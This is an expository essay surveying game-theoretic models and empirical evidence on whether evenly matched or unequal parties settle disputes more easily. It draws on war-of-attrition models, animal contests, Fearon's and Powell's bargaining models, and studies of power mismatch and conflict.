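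Myatt concludes that exit is instant only if the disturbance is very small, and that in realistic cases it is merely rapid. In one of Myatt's examples, each player loses 1 per unit of time spent waiting, the prize is worth 1 on average to A and two thirds to B, and the deadline is at time 10. B is at a disadvantage but does not always give up at once. With a typical valuation, it wins 15 percent of the time, although it has a 37 percent chance of valuing the prize more than A does.

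*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) finds that a small chance of obstinacy selects a single equilibrium only if there is an upper limit on how much a party could value the prize. Without a limit, many equilibria remain. This is hard to reconcile with Myatt's finding of a single equilibrium for unlimited valuations, and it matters for conflicts over sacred values, where a party may set no limit on what it would sacrifice.

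Inequality also does not always prevent delay when conditions change over time. *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty* (Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti, 2022) models two firms that share a fluctuating market and would recover different amounts by closing. It constructs an equilibrium in which both firms still hold out for a while.

Real strength seems to matter in laboratory tests. *War of Attrition: Evidence from a Laboratory Experiment on Market Exit* reports 3,800 standoffs based on Fudenberg and Tirole's model. The less efficient firm usually left, and the timing roughly matched the theory. In *Fight or Flight*, van Leeuwen, Offerman and van de Ven let players attack, flee or wait. In their theory, if frightening off an opponent is worth a moderate amount, weaker players flee before the others attack, so a period of waiting reduces the number of battles. The experiment supported their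 main predictions, though some players attacked when it was unprofitable.

Myatt offers a reason why real standoffs last longer than his result implies. The party that looks weaker may hold on in the hope that news will make it look like the stronger one. This seems most likely when the two look close in strength, because a small piece of news could then be enough, while a wide gap would take a dramatic surprise to reverse.

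Myatt applies the argument to governments that put off dealing with their debts while social groups wait for each other to accept higher taxes. Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen, who first modelled such delays as a war of attrition, observed that Britain stabilised its finances quickly after the First World War because the Conservatives were dominant, and that it did so in ways that favoured Conservative supporters. Myatt interprets this as a case where everyone could see which side would outlast the other.

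### Smaller demands and better alternatives

Each party in Maynard Smith's model wants the whole prize. Abreu and Gul let the parties choose how much to demand, which changes the result for equals. Suppose two equally patient parties are dividing a prize worth 1, and A demands 0.6 while B demands 0.7. B would get 0.4 by giving in, while A would get only 0.3. Delay therefore hurts B more, because B is putting off a larger amount. A has to quit a third faster than B to keep B willing to wait, so A builds a reputation for obstinacy a third faster. If each looks 1 percent likely to be obstinate after making its demand, B gives in at once with probability 0.68.

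The party that demands less is stronger, which gives both a reason to ask for less. Abreu and Gul show that if the parties have a wide choice of demands and obstinacy is very rare, delay disappears and each party's share is inversely proportional to its impatience. Equally patient parties get half each, and if B is twice as impatient as A, B gets a third. The balance between the parties affects the terms but not the delay, as in Fearon's model. If obstinacy is more common, some delay remains.

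How much equals waste in a war of attrition depends heavily on whether they can ask for less than everything. Two neighbours who disagree about how much water to take from a river can moderate their demands, but it is harder to see what a moderate demand would be if one wants to dam the river and the other wants it to run free.

Good alternatives can also end a standoff. *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties* (Compte and Jehiel, 2002) studies bargainers who can leave for an outside option. Suppose B insists on 0.7 of a surplus of 1, and A can get 0.4 by leaving. A will leave rather than accept 0.3, so B gains nothing by pretending to be obstinate. The paper shows that when leaving is better than giving in to an inflexible demand, ordinary bargainers reveal that they are not obstinate as soon as they can. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success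 of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) finds a similar result when only the buyer can leave, and the buyer's valuation and alternative are both private. If commitment to a fixed price is very rare and the possible buyers are varied enough, the buyer accepts or leaves immediately.

Parties to a value conflict often cannot leave it. People who disagree about the law of their country have to live under the same law unless one group emigrates. Attacking could be a dangerous alternative to giving in. If two equals would each lose 0.1 by fighting, an attack is worth 0.4 to either of them, so a party that insisted on 0.7, leaving the other 0.3, would provoke a war instead of a concession. Ordinary parties would then have less reason to pretend to be obstinate, but anyone who really was obstinate would cause a war. A weaker party facing a dominant opponent does not have the alternative of attacking.

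### Evidence from animals

If animals quit only when they reach their own limit, a weak animal may waste a lot of energy against a rival that was always going to win. It would do better to compare their strengths and leave early. In 1983, Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar proposed the sequential assessment model, in which each exchange in a fight gives both animals an imprecise measurement of their relative strength. Repeated exchanges make the estimate more accurate, as in statistical sampling, and an animal leaves once it is confident enough that it is the weaker. The smaller the difference, the more exchanges this takes, so evenly matched fights should last longer and become more violent.

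Zebrafish fit this pattern. In *Zebrafish aggression on the sub-second time scale*, the larger fish won 20 of the 25 fights that had a clear winner. Among fights with a phase in which both fish attacked, those between fish that differed more in size tended to be shorter (correlation −0.47), though size difference left much of the variation in length unexplained.

Biologists found the same relationship in many species and took it as evidence that animals compare themselves with their rivals. Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, warned that it can arise without any comparison. If every animal had a strength from 1 to 10 and gave up after that number of minutes, regardless of its opponent, a fight between a 9 and an 8 would last eight minutes and one between a 9 and a 2 would last two. The length depends only on the loser's strength, so a fight between a 3 and a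 2 would also last two minutes. Fights between unequal animals would still tend to be shorter, because the loser tends to be weaker when the difference is large.

If Taylor and Elwood's alternative is right, equality does not itself prolong a fight, even if equals are found to fight for longer, and two weak equals will finish quickly. Researchers distinguish the explanations by checking whether the winner's strength affects how long the fight lasts. If animals compare strengths, a stronger winner should make the fight shorter, because the loser sees sooner that it is outmatched. If each animal attends only to its own limit and is worn down only by its own exertions, the winner's strength should make little difference. Another test uses evenly matched pairs. According to *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics*, models in which animals compare strengths predict that such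 fights last equally long whether both animals are strong or both are weak.

Among the zebrafish, fights were shorter when the winner was larger, which counts against a pure war of attrition. But injuries make this result harder to interpret, because a strong winner may quickly hurt the loser enough to push it to its limit, even if the loser never compares itself with the winner.

Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025), in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*, combined results from 36 species. In the 22 species that fight with weapons, fights lasted longer when the loser was stronger, and the winner's strength had no consistent effect, as in a war of attrition. The researchers had expected animals with dangerous weapons to compare strengths instead, because a hopeless fight would harm them most. Of the 14 species with less dangerous fights, five seemed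 to compare strengths, five seemed not to, and four fitted neither description.

Massote and colleagues suggest that the stakes explain the difference. In some fig wasps, a male that loses a fight rarely gets another chance to breed, and males fight on against stronger rivals, sometimes to the death. A male damselfly that loses can look for another territory, and males of some damselfly species assess their opponents. If this is right, a clear difference in strength settles disputes early only when losing would not harm the weaker side too much. That is close to Organski's condition for the weak to give way. The explanation is speculative, since the researchers had no direct measure of how much losing harms a male of each species over his lifetime.

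In *What Determines the Duration of War?*, the biologist Mark Briffa (2014) applied the same test to 44 wars between pairs of states from 1823 to 2003, measuring national power by population, military strength and industry. The more powerful the loser was, the longer the war lasted, and the same was true of the winner. If losers gave up after recognising that they were outmatched, wars with more powerful winners should have been shorter. Wars between unequal states did tend to be shorter, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

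This suggests that powerful states fight long wars because they can keep going, and that equality adds little. But Briffa left out wars without a clear winner, including those that ended in stalemate. If evenly matched states are more likely to reach a stalemate, the sample omits many of the long standoffs the theory predicts. The sample also includes only disputes that became wars, so it provides no evidence on how often a weaker state gave way before fighting began.

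## The case that evenly matched parties settle more easily

A weaker state can give way before a fight starts only if the stronger state demands something the weaker one can bear to lose. Arnold Wolfers doubted that strong states would keep their demands that moderate. In a passage Powell quotes, he says that a balance of power may protect peace better in the long run than the hegemony of even those countries that seem peace-loving at the time, because a balance restrains every nation. Quincy Wright, in *A Study of War*, applied the idea to a world with only two states. He expected it to be very unstable unless the two were nearly equal in power or their frontiers were far apart or hard to cross.

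### Restraint

When A grows stronger, B becomes more willing to accept any given demand, but A also demands more. Powell observes that the preponderance school stresses the first effect and the balance-of-power school the second. In the earlier example, where A did not know B's costs of fighting, the two effects cancelled out until A's chance of winning passed 85 percent.

Wolfers is right only if A's demands grow faster than B's willingness to concede, which can happen if B has a minimum that doesn't depend on the odds. Suppose each party would lose 0.1 by fighting, and B will not accept less than 0.3 of the prize. If A's chance of winning, p, is 0.5, the minimum makes no difference, because B would concede at most 0.6 anyway. At p = 0.7, it halves the bargaining range, leaving only 0.6 to 0.7 for A. Above p = 0.8, no bargain is possible. At p = 0.85, for example, A insists on at least 0.75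 and B refuses the remaining 0.25, even though it can expect only 0.05 from a fight.

B's refusal looks foolish if B cares only about the size of its share. But people do reject terms they find humiliating, and a religious community may regard some concessions as the end of the community. *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) mentions another motive, which the biologist Alan Grafen called the desperado effect. If differences in strength are permanent, a weak individual that always gives in will always lose out, so fighting may be its best chance even if it will probably lose.

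Equal strength restrains demands only if the parties already hold roughly equal shares. If one of two equally strong parties holds nearly everything, the other has a strong reason to demand more, which is the danger Powell emphasises.

### What a fight between equals costs

Fearon's model takes the costs of fighting as given. But in lawsuits, lobbying campaigns and arms races, the parties choose how much to spend, and they usually spend more when the outcome is close. The economist Gordon Tullock developed the standard model of such contests.

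A and B compete for a prize worth 1. They choose efforts xA and xB, and A wins with probability xA/(xA + xB). Each unit of effort costs A an amount cA and costs B an amount cB. (Here these are prices per unit of effort, whereas in Fearon's model they were the total costs of a fight.) A should add effort until one more unit costs as much as it adds to A's expected winnings:

xB / (xA + xB)² = cA

The condition for B is the same with the letters exchanged. Multiplying A's condition by xA and B's by xB makes the left-hand sides identical, so cA·xA = cB·xB. The two parties therefore spend the same amount, and the stronger one wins more often because its money buys more effort. Solving the equations gives A a winning chance of p = cB/(cA + cB), and the parties' combined spending is

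2·cA·cB / (cA + cB)² = 2p(1 − p)

Evenly matched parties together spend half the value of the prize on fighting. If B must spend nine times as much as A for the same effort, the total falls to 18% of the prize, because B is unlikely to win and so spends little, which lets A win without spending much either. Since a settlement saves whatever the parties would have spent on fighting, equals have the most to gain from one.

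Misjudgements also do more damage when the parties are evenly matched, as the discussion of mutual optimism showed. The table combines the example from that discussion, in which each party overrates its own strength by 20 percent, with the costs from Tullock's contest.

| Strength, A to B | Combined cost of fighting | Range for A's share | Gap between the parties' estimates | Gap as a share of the cost |
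|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.091 | 18% |
| 2 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 to 0.89 | 0.081 | 18% |
| 4 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.64 to 0.96 | 0.058 | 18% |
| 9 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.81 to 0.99 | 0.033 | 18% |

The last column barely changes because the gap and the cost are both roughly proportional to p(1 − p). Evenly matched parties misjudge their chances by more, but settling also saves them proportionally more.

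So this part of the dispute turns on how the cost of fighting varies with the balance. If the cost is fixed, as it was when the example first came up, mutual optimism does more harm between equals. If it rises with closeness as in Tullock's contest, the balance makes almost no difference for errors of ordinary size. (Very large errors still do somewhat more harm at parity. If each party plans its spending on its own mistaken belief and assumes that the other shares it, a deal becomes impossible once equals overrate themselves about 2.4 times over, compared with a little over three times at nine to one.)

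Parity makes settling easier if losses from fighting rise even more steeply as the parties become more evenly matched. In the earlier figures, a long fight between equals causes total losses of 0.4, and a quick one-sided fight causes 0.1. At parity, the 20 percent misjudgement then uses up 23 percent of what the parties could save by settling, compared with 58 percent at four to one.

Wittman (2009) reaches a similar conclusion in *Bargaining in the Shadow of War*, using a different model in which each side has private but incomplete information about how a war would go. The relative cost of war can radically change which disputes end in war. According to Herbst and colleagues, similar strength can make conflict more or less likely in that model, depending on how costly war is.

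If a fight would destroy at least half the prize, even a party certain of victory could expect no more than half, so it would accept an equal division. Bester and Wärneryd (2006) prove in *Conflict and the Social Contract* that this holds whatever the parties privately know about their own strength. If a fight would destroy less than half, whether the parties can always agree depends on what each believes about the other.

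Suppose each party is either weak or strong and knows only its own type, and a strong party beats a weak one 90 percent of the time. If each is equally likely to be weak or strong, peace can be guaranteed only if a fight would destroy at least 29 percent of the prize. That figure falls to 14 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of being strong, and rises to 39 percent if each has an 80 percent chance of being weak. The parties look evenly matched to an outsider in all three cases, but agreement is easiest when both are probably strong and hardest when both are probably weak, because a party that knows it is strong expects an easier victory over an opponent that is probably weak.

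### When the stronger party prefers to fight

Organski thought that the strong need not fight to get what they want. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, describe a situation where the stronger party would rather fight, although neither side has private information. Each side first makes an investment that the other can see, such as buying weapons or hiring lawyers. They then either spend more on a fight or bargain under the threat of one. If they bargain, they share equally what they save by not fighting.

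Suppose investment matters half as much as later effort, and A would win a fight 90 percent of the time. If both expect to fight, A invests 0.081 and B invests 0.009, since B will probably lose. Each then spends 0.09 on the fight. A's expected gain is 0.9 − 0.081 − 0.09 = 0.729, and B's is 0.001.

If both expect to bargain, B invests far more than if both expect to fight, because it can use its weapons as a threat without bearing the losses of a war. A has to match it, so each invests 0.094. A gets three quarters of the prize and keeps 0.656 after its investment, while B keeps 0.156. Bargaining wastes less in total, but A does better by fighting. Two equals would each gain 0.375 from bargaining and 0.125 from fighting, so neither would choose to fight. In this example, A prefers to fight once its chance of winning passes about 84 percent.

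How the parties bargain also matters. Schaller and Skaperdas find that a stronger party almost always prefers conflict when the weaker one can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, which lets the weaker party keep everything saved by not fighting. They conclude that balanced institutions keep the peace in labour relations, and they quote the American judge Louis Brandeis, who thought that employers and workers "must be nearly equal in strength if justice is to be worked out".

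The argument's weak point is that A must rule out bargaining before anyone invests, even though both sides would save money by settling afterward. If B expects A to change its mind then, B will arm as heavily as it would for bargaining, and A will lose the advantage it hoped for. The argument also assumes the two sides cannot agree to limit their investments, although in the example such an agreement could leave both better off than a fight.

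The paper cites the United States, which has fought only vastly weaker opponents since it invaded Grenada in 1983, as evidence that great inequality can lead to war. But the United States is much stronger than almost every other country, so almost any war it fought would be against a much weaker opponent. The example also leaves out the weak states that gave in without a war. The paper also cites Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki's work on chimpanzees and nomadic hunter-gatherers, which is stronger evidence. Groups of both attack when they greatly outnumber their victims and can kill at little risk to themselves.

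### Agreeing on how unequal the terms should be

Even when many settlements would suit both sides, they have to pick the same one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) noted how often long negotiations over complicated formulas end simply in equal shares. An equal split stands out, and each side can expect the other to notice it. This matters most when the parties cannot communicate, but Schelling thought it mattered in open negotiation too. According to the survey *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, he argued that talks eventually reach a last moment when each party must decide what to accept without knowing what the other will do.

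Suppose two parties in Tullock's contest each write down a demand, and they fight if the demands add up to more than the prize. If they are equally strong, any share from 0.25 to 0.75 of the prize is at least as good for both as fighting, and half is the obvious choice. If A is nine times as strong as B, the range for A's share is 0.81 to 0.99. A could argue for 0.99 because B can expect only 0.01 from a fight, and B could argue equally well for 0.81 because that is all A can expect. They may agree that A should get more but still fight because they disagree about how much more.

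An equal split does not require the two sides to be exactly equal in strength. A's expected gain from fighting in Tullock's contest is p², which stays below one half until A is about 2.4 times as strong as B. Beyond that point, A would rather fight than take half. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) call this "dominant bargaining power", meaning that one side's fallback is worth more than half of what the two sides are dividing.

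The same limit applies to tossing a coin for an indivisible prize, which *When Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) examines. A fair coin gives each side an even chance of winning, so a much stronger party will refuse it. A weighted lottery could satisfy both, but they would have to agree on the weights first.

Unequal parties sometimes have an obvious solution. Schelling's examples include shares in proportion to population or national income, and shares carried over from an earlier, logically irrelevant negotiation. But two countries might well disagree about whether to use population or income, since each will prefer the measure that favours it. This difficulty largely disappears when someone else proposes the terms. In the laboratory, Herbst and colleagues found that inequality led to more conflict when the players chose their own demands, but not when they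 received a ready-made proposal.

An equal split can be a poor choice even for equals. Kamranzadeh and Zheng (2023), in *Unequal Peace*, study a mediator who proposes a division to two contestants. Each contestant is either weak or strong, and only that contestant knows which. If either refuses, they compete by spending resources, and the higher spender wins. A contestant who accepts an equal division may look weak, and a rival who refuses the division will exploit that impression in the fight.

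When both contestants are more likely to be weak than strong, no proposal can guarantee peace, and the best one gives one side much more than the other. The favoured side always accepts, so its acceptance reveals nothing. The other side can then safely accept too, because its acceptance ends the dispute. The paper compares this to the Pope's mediation between Argentina and Chile over the Beagle Channel. He proposed giving Chile all the disputed islands and Argentina only navigation rights and a share in some of the sea's resources. Chile accepted at once, and Argentina eventually did too.

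### Equal partners and private values

In a value conflict, each party may be unsure how much the other cares, and an unscrupulous party can exaggerate. A theorem about business partners shows how equality can reduce the incentive to exaggerate. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer, 1987) considers people who own an asset together and want one of them to take it over, such as a divorcing couple with a house. Each knows only how much the house is worth to them. The paper examines whether some procedure can always give the house to the person who values it most, without outside money and without leaving anyone worse off on average than if they had kept their share.

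Four years earlier, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite had proved that no such procedure exists for a single owner and a buyer, unless they know from the start that a sale is worthwhile. The owner gains by overstating the value and the buyer by understating it, so some worthwhile sales fall through. A half-owner does not know whether they will end up buying or selling, so overstating the value might make them overpay for the other half, and understating it might make them sell their own half too cheaply.

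The exact limits can be worked out for two partners whose valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the house always goes to the partner who values it more, a partner with valuation v gets it with probability v. For that partner to have no reason to lie about v, their expected payoff must rise with v at rate v, so it equals u + v²/2, where u is a base payment. Keeping a share r of the house would be worth rv. Taking part compares least favourably with keeping the share when v = r, so a partner with share r will take part only if u is at least r²/2.

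The higher of the two valuations averages 2/3, and the v²/2 terms use up 1/3 on average. That leaves 1/3 for the two base payments, so an efficient procedure exists only if

r² + (1 − r)² ≤ 2/3

Equal partners need only 1/2, so they meet the condition comfortably. The condition holds as long as each partner owns between about 21 and 79 percent. It fails when one partner owns everything, which is Myerson and Satterthwaite's result.

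Cramton and colleagues prove that equal partners can always dissolve their partnership efficiently, whatever the distribution of valuations, if each partner's valuation is drawn independently from the same distribution. They can use a simple auction in which the higher bidder takes the house and pays the other partner half of an agreed price between the two bids. With the uniform valuations in the example, this auction works only if the larger share is no more than 57.7 percent. Partners with less equal shares need side payments before the bidding. The limit differs for other distributions, and any partnership without a sole owner can be dissolved efficiently under some distribution.

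Ownership shares resemble fighting strength in that both determine what a party gets by refusing a deal. An owner with share r who values the whole asset at v keeps rv by refusing to sell, and a party with probability p of winning a fight can expect pv, minus the cost of fighting, by refusing to settle. If fighting cost nothing, the same calculation would apply with p in place of r, and efficient settlement would become impossible once one party's chance of winning passed 79 percent. But fighting does have a cost, which weakens the parallel. If each party would lose 1/6 by fighting, a third of the average valuation, an efficient procedure exists at any balance of power.

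The parallel fails in other ways too. Courts protect the partners' shares. The partners can also compensate each other with money, but people in a dispute over religion or law might find such an offer insulting. Under the theorem, it is a failure if the house stays with someone who values it less, even when nobody fights. If a dominant party keeps a valley it hardly cares about, the outcome is inefficient, but there isn't necessarily a war. Partners also know their shares, whereas opponents often misjudge each other's strength.

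The parties may also know things that affect the asset's value to both of them, as when one partner has seen the builder's report on the house. Moldovanu's *How to Dissolve a Partnership* finds that unequal information is then a major obstacle too, whereas with purely private values the main difficulty is unequal shares. So the theorem supports parity most clearly in disputes where the parties can pay each other and are uncertain only about how much the other cares.

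### Hume, Melos and the hurting stalemate

David Hume makes a philosophical case for parity in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are too weak to resist them or make them feel their resentment. He thinks humans ought to treat these creatures gently but would not owe them justice or have to respect their property, because society requires some equality and here there would be only command and obedience. He adds that superiority over the native peoples of America tempted European colonists to throw off the restraints of justice and even of humanity. Hume's argument explains why the strong may offer unfair terms or none at all. The main objection is that obedience also avoids a fight, since the powerless creatures would give up whatever humans wanted, as Organski would predict.

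According to Thucydides, Athenian envoys came to the small island of Melos in 416 BC and told its leaders that questions of justice arise only between equals in power. They offered to let the Melians keep their land if they paid tribute to Athens. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Athens failed to get a settlement despite being much stronger, but many other Greek cities did pay it tribute. The Melians refused partly because they hoped that Sparta and the gods would help them, so they disagreed with the Athenians about their chances of holding out.

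The political scientist I. William Zartman argues that warring parties become ready to negotiate in a "mutually hurting stalemate", when neither can escalate to victory and the deadlock is painful for both. They must also see some prospect of a negotiated way out. One of his examples is El Salvador, where left-wing rebels launched a major offensive in November 1989 and occupied parts of the capital. The population did not rise up to join them, but the army could not destroy them. The two sides signed a peace agreement in January 1992. Critics reply that observers can often recognise such a stalemate only after talks have succeeded, and that pain can harden people instead of making them compromise. The more serious objection, for the question of parity, is that the parties usually reach a stalemate only by fighting. El Salvador's civil war had lasted nearly ten years by the time of the offensive,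 and it killed about 75,000 people in all.

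## The case that the balance itself does not decide

As one party grows stronger, it demands more and its opponent concedes more. If the two effects are the same size, the balance of power changes the terms of a settlement but not the chance of reaching one. Wittman (1979), in *How a War Ends*, applied this reasoning to wars already under way, which continue until both sides believe a settlement would leave them better off. If A wins a battle that raises its chance of winning the war from 50 to 70 percent, the least that A will accept and the most that B will concede both rise by a fifth of what is at stake, so they have as much room to settle as before the battle.

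Wittman also found that a lull in the fighting can prolong a war. If the lull halves what each side would lose by fighting on, from 0.1 to 0.05, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. Two sides whose estimates of A's chances differ by 0.15 could have settled before the lull but cannot settle during it.

### A single final offer

In 1992 James Fearon found that the chance of war does not depend on the balance of power when one party makes a single final offer. His 1995 article sets out the model, in which A seizes part of the disputed prize and B either accepts the new division or goes to war to reverse it. Both know A's chance of winning, p, but A does not know B's cost of fighting, cB.

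Write the share that A takes as p + y. B gets 1 − p − y by accepting and 1 − p − cB by fighting, so it fights if its cost is less than y. Let H(y) be the probability of that. A's expected result is

H(y)(p − cA) + (1 − H(y))(p + y) = p + (1 − H(y))y − H(y)cA

The right-hand side contains p only as an added constant, so the best y for A is the same at any p. The risk of war, H(y), is therefore also the same.

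Suppose A would lose 0.1 by fighting and B's loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A's best choice is y = 0.05, which leads to war a quarter of the time. This risk is the same whether A's chance of winning is 30 or 80 percent. As in the earlier example where B had two possible losses, the risk falls only when A is close to dominance, which here means a chance of winning above 95 percent.

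The two effects cancel only if A's losses from fighting do not change as A grows stronger. If a stronger A would lose 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would take a larger share relative to its strength, and the risk of war would rise from 25 to 37.5 percent.

This view is now common among scholars of war. An essay from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC, 2025) states that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

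### What each party already holds

Powell reached a different result by changing what happens while the parties bargain. In his model, A keeps its status quo share, q, and B keeps 1 − q until they agree on a new division or one of them attacks. They take turns making offers, and the party that receives an offer can accept it, make a counteroffer, or go to war. Both know p, but neither knows the other's cost of fighting.

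Powell calls a party dissatisfied if it would rather fight than keep what it has. A is dissatisfied if p − cA is greater than q, and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − cB is greater than 1 − q. They cannot both be dissatisfied, because adding the two conditions gives 1 − cA − cB > 1, which is impossible when cA and cB, the losses from fighting, are positive. If two equally strong parties divide a prize so that A has 90 percent of it, B may well want a war, but A has a great deal to lose from one.

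The argument assumes that the parties agree about p and that striking first brings no advantage. If each party overrates its own chances by enough, both can be dissatisfied at once. Two equals who hold half each can also both be dissatisfied if a surprise attack would be worth 0.6 of the total to either of them.

When neither party is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war and the status quo continues. War becomes possible when one party is dissatisfied and the other has to guess how much would satisfy it.

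A dissatisfied A either accepts B's offer or attacks, and never makes a counteroffer. If it asked for more, it would have to live with the status quo in the meantime, which it likes less than war. Waiting could be worthwhile only if B might eventually offer terms better than war. But B never offers more than it would take to satisfy the toughest opponent it might be facing. The toughest A that might make a counteroffer would therefore be waiting for terms no better than war, so it does better to attack at once. The same then applies to the next toughest, and so on, until only a satisfied A would make a counteroffer. B can safely ignore that counteroffer, because a satisfied A will accept any improvement on the status quo.

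This part of the model may be too stark. Leventoğlu and Tarar found that a dissatisfied party can reach a deal through counteroffers if it is patient, which suggests that some real disputes would lead to delay instead of war.

### The chance of war

To calculate the chance of war, Powell assumes that each party's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose p is greater than q, so that A is the party that may be dissatisfied. If B offers A a share x, A attacks when its cost is less than p − x, and the probability of that is also p − x. B's expected result is

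(p − x)(1 − p − cB) + (1 − p + x)(1 − x)

B's expected payoff is highest when it offers x = p − (1 − cB)/2, which creates a war risk of (1 − cB)/2. The less B would lose by fighting (the smaller cB is), the less it offers and the more risk it accepts.

But B gains nothing by offering less than q, because A can keep q by refusing. When B's cost is less than 1 − 2(p − q), the formula gives an amount below q, so B concedes nothing and A attacks with probability p − q.

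Now call the gap between power and holdings g, so g = p − q. When g is at most one half, B concedes nothing with probability 1 − 2g, and the risk of war is then g. With probability 2g, B's cost is high enough that it concedes something. The risk then lies anywhere between 0 and g, depending on B's cost, and averages g/2. The overall chance of war is

(1 − 2g)g + 2g × g/2 = g − g²

If g is more than one half, B always concedes something. The risk then lies between 0 and one half and averages 1/4. The same reasoning applies with the parties reversed when q is greater than p, so the general result is

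chance of war = |p − q| − |p − q|² if |p − q| is at most 1/2, and 1/4 if it is larger

| A's chance of winning, p | A's status quo share, q | Party that may attack | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Neither | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | B | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | A | 0.24 |

Parity is safe only when the parties also have equal holdings. A party with a 90 percent chance of winning is no threat if it already holds 90 percent of the prize, but it may attack if it holds only half.

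The flat part of the formula matches Fearon's result. Once the gap passes one half, q no longer limits what B would offer, so further changes in the balance make no difference. In Fearon's model q never matters, because A can take what it wants and leave B to start the war. Both situations occur in value conflicts. A company that floods a valley before anyone can stop it acts like A in Fearon's model, while two parties that must both agree before a law can change are closer to Powell's.

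Powell notes that the analysis applies to policies as well as territory. If a valley is wild now, the people who want it left wild already have everything they want from it. If they and their opponents are equally strong, the gap is one half, where the chance of war is highest. If they are much stronger than their opponents, the gap is small.

### How large a gap is dangerous

The finding that war never happens when power matches holdings applies for any beliefs about costs, as long as neither party enjoys gambling. It still applies if a party's expected costs fall as it grows stronger. When power does not match holdings, the size of the risk depends on the numbers assumed. A cost of 1 would mean that fighting does as much harm as losing the whole prize, which is high for most disputes.

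If costs range from 0 to 0.2, the chance of war reaches 1/4 at a gap of only 0.1. Parties that care intensely about a value conflict have low costs relative to the stake, so even a slight mismatch between power and holdings can be as dangerous for them as a large one.

However, a mismatch isn't always dangerous. If costs range from 0.05 to 0.25, the chance of war never exceeds about 6 percent. If they range from 0.1 to 0.3, there is no war at any gap, because B always prefers to offer enough to satisfy even the toughest A. B is equally uncertain about A's cost in these examples, but when A is sure to lose something by fighting, a smaller offer is enough to keep the peace, and B also has more to lose from war. A mismatch gives one party a reason to fight, but whether war follows depends on how well the other party can judge what would satisfy it and on how much both would lose.

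### When institutions fix the shares

In Powell's model, the satisfied party can reduce the danger by making concessions. Concessions may be difficult if a constitution or an established system of government determines who gets what. In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) distinguish a party's military power, which is its chance of winning a war (corresponding to p), from its political power, which determines its share in peacetime (corresponding to q).

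In their simplest version, the parties cannot renegotiate the peacetime shares. War would cost each of them the same amount, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and both learn the amount before deciding whether to fight. If p is greater than q, A attacks when the cost is less than p − q, so the chance of war equals this gap. A gap of 0.4 leads to war 40 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent in Powell's model. With a gap of 0.9, the figures are 90 and 25 percent. The ability to make concessions therefore matters most when the gap is large.

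Herrera and colleagues also consider wars that may be indecisive, which weakens the claim that a match between power and holdings guarantees peace. Suppose A has an 80 percent chance of winning and already holds 80 percent of the prize. A decisive war would give A no more on average than it already has. But if a war would only move A's share up or down by 0.1, A gains 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 on average, because it will probably win. If the new share lasts for two periods, the total gain is 0.12. A attacks if war would cost less than that, which happens 12 percent of the time.

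Equals with equal holdings have no such incentive, since each is as likely to lose as to gain. So the two safe cases in the table are not equally safe if wars can end with small gains. This gives some support to Wolfers's claim that a balance restrains everyone. The incentive also disappears when A is completely dominant and already holds everything.

The paper also explains why some wars continue after the first round. Suppose a group has a 60 percent chance of winning a war but only 10 percent of political power, a gap of 50 percentage points. A partial victory might raise its chance of winning the next war to 80 percent but its political share to just 15 percent, because political power that is already very lopsided changes more slowly in the model. The gap is then 65 points, so the group has more reason to fight than before it won. Herrera and colleagues give the Houthis in Yemen, who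 began a civil war in 2014, as an example of a group with considerable military strength and little political power.

### Evidence on mismatch

Herrera and colleagues tested the idea on 325 pairs of neighbouring countries between 1960 and 2011. They measured each country's relative military power by its share of the pair's troops, and its relative political power by its share of the pair's combined GDP. When the mismatch between these two shares was 10 percentage points larger, the odds of a new conflict were 23 to 28 percent higher, depending on which other factors they controlled for.

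This is weak evidence for the theory. GDP is a poor indicator of how much of a disputed territory a country holds, and it is also a source of military strength. A country with many soldiers for the size of its economy may have recruited them because it expected a war. Herrera and colleagues present the results as correlations and leave causation to later work.

Morelli, Ogliari and Hong (2024), in *Power Mismatch and Civil Conflict*, studied ethnic groups in Africa and the Middle East. They measured political power more directly, in part by the ethnicity of cabinet members. They estimated military power by applying machine learning to data on the groups' characteristics and the outcomes of past civil conflicts. Groups with a higher mismatch between the two were 30 to 50 percent more likely to fight their government. The paper recommends that peace settlements aim to reduce mismatches instead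 of only making political power more equal. Giving two groups equal representation could create a mismatch if one is much stronger.

High-mismatch groups tended to fight over control of the central government. According to Economic Policy's *Mismatches in ethnic groups’ political and military power*, a summary of the study, mismatch matters less in conflicts over territory or secession. One possible reason is that a group that wants its own state may remain dissatisfied even if it has its full share of cabinet seats.

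Territory provides a clearer measure of holdings in disputes between countries. Bell (2017), in *Power, territory, and interstate conflict*, examined cases where the weaker of two states controls land that both claim. As the stronger state gains more power, the gap between its power and its holdings widens, so Powell's model predicts a greater risk of war. Bell reports that conflict does become more likely to begin. This counts against the preponderance school, which would expect a growing imbalance to make conflict less likely. The finding concerns cases where the weaker side holds the disputed land, so it does not show that imbalance is dangerous in general.

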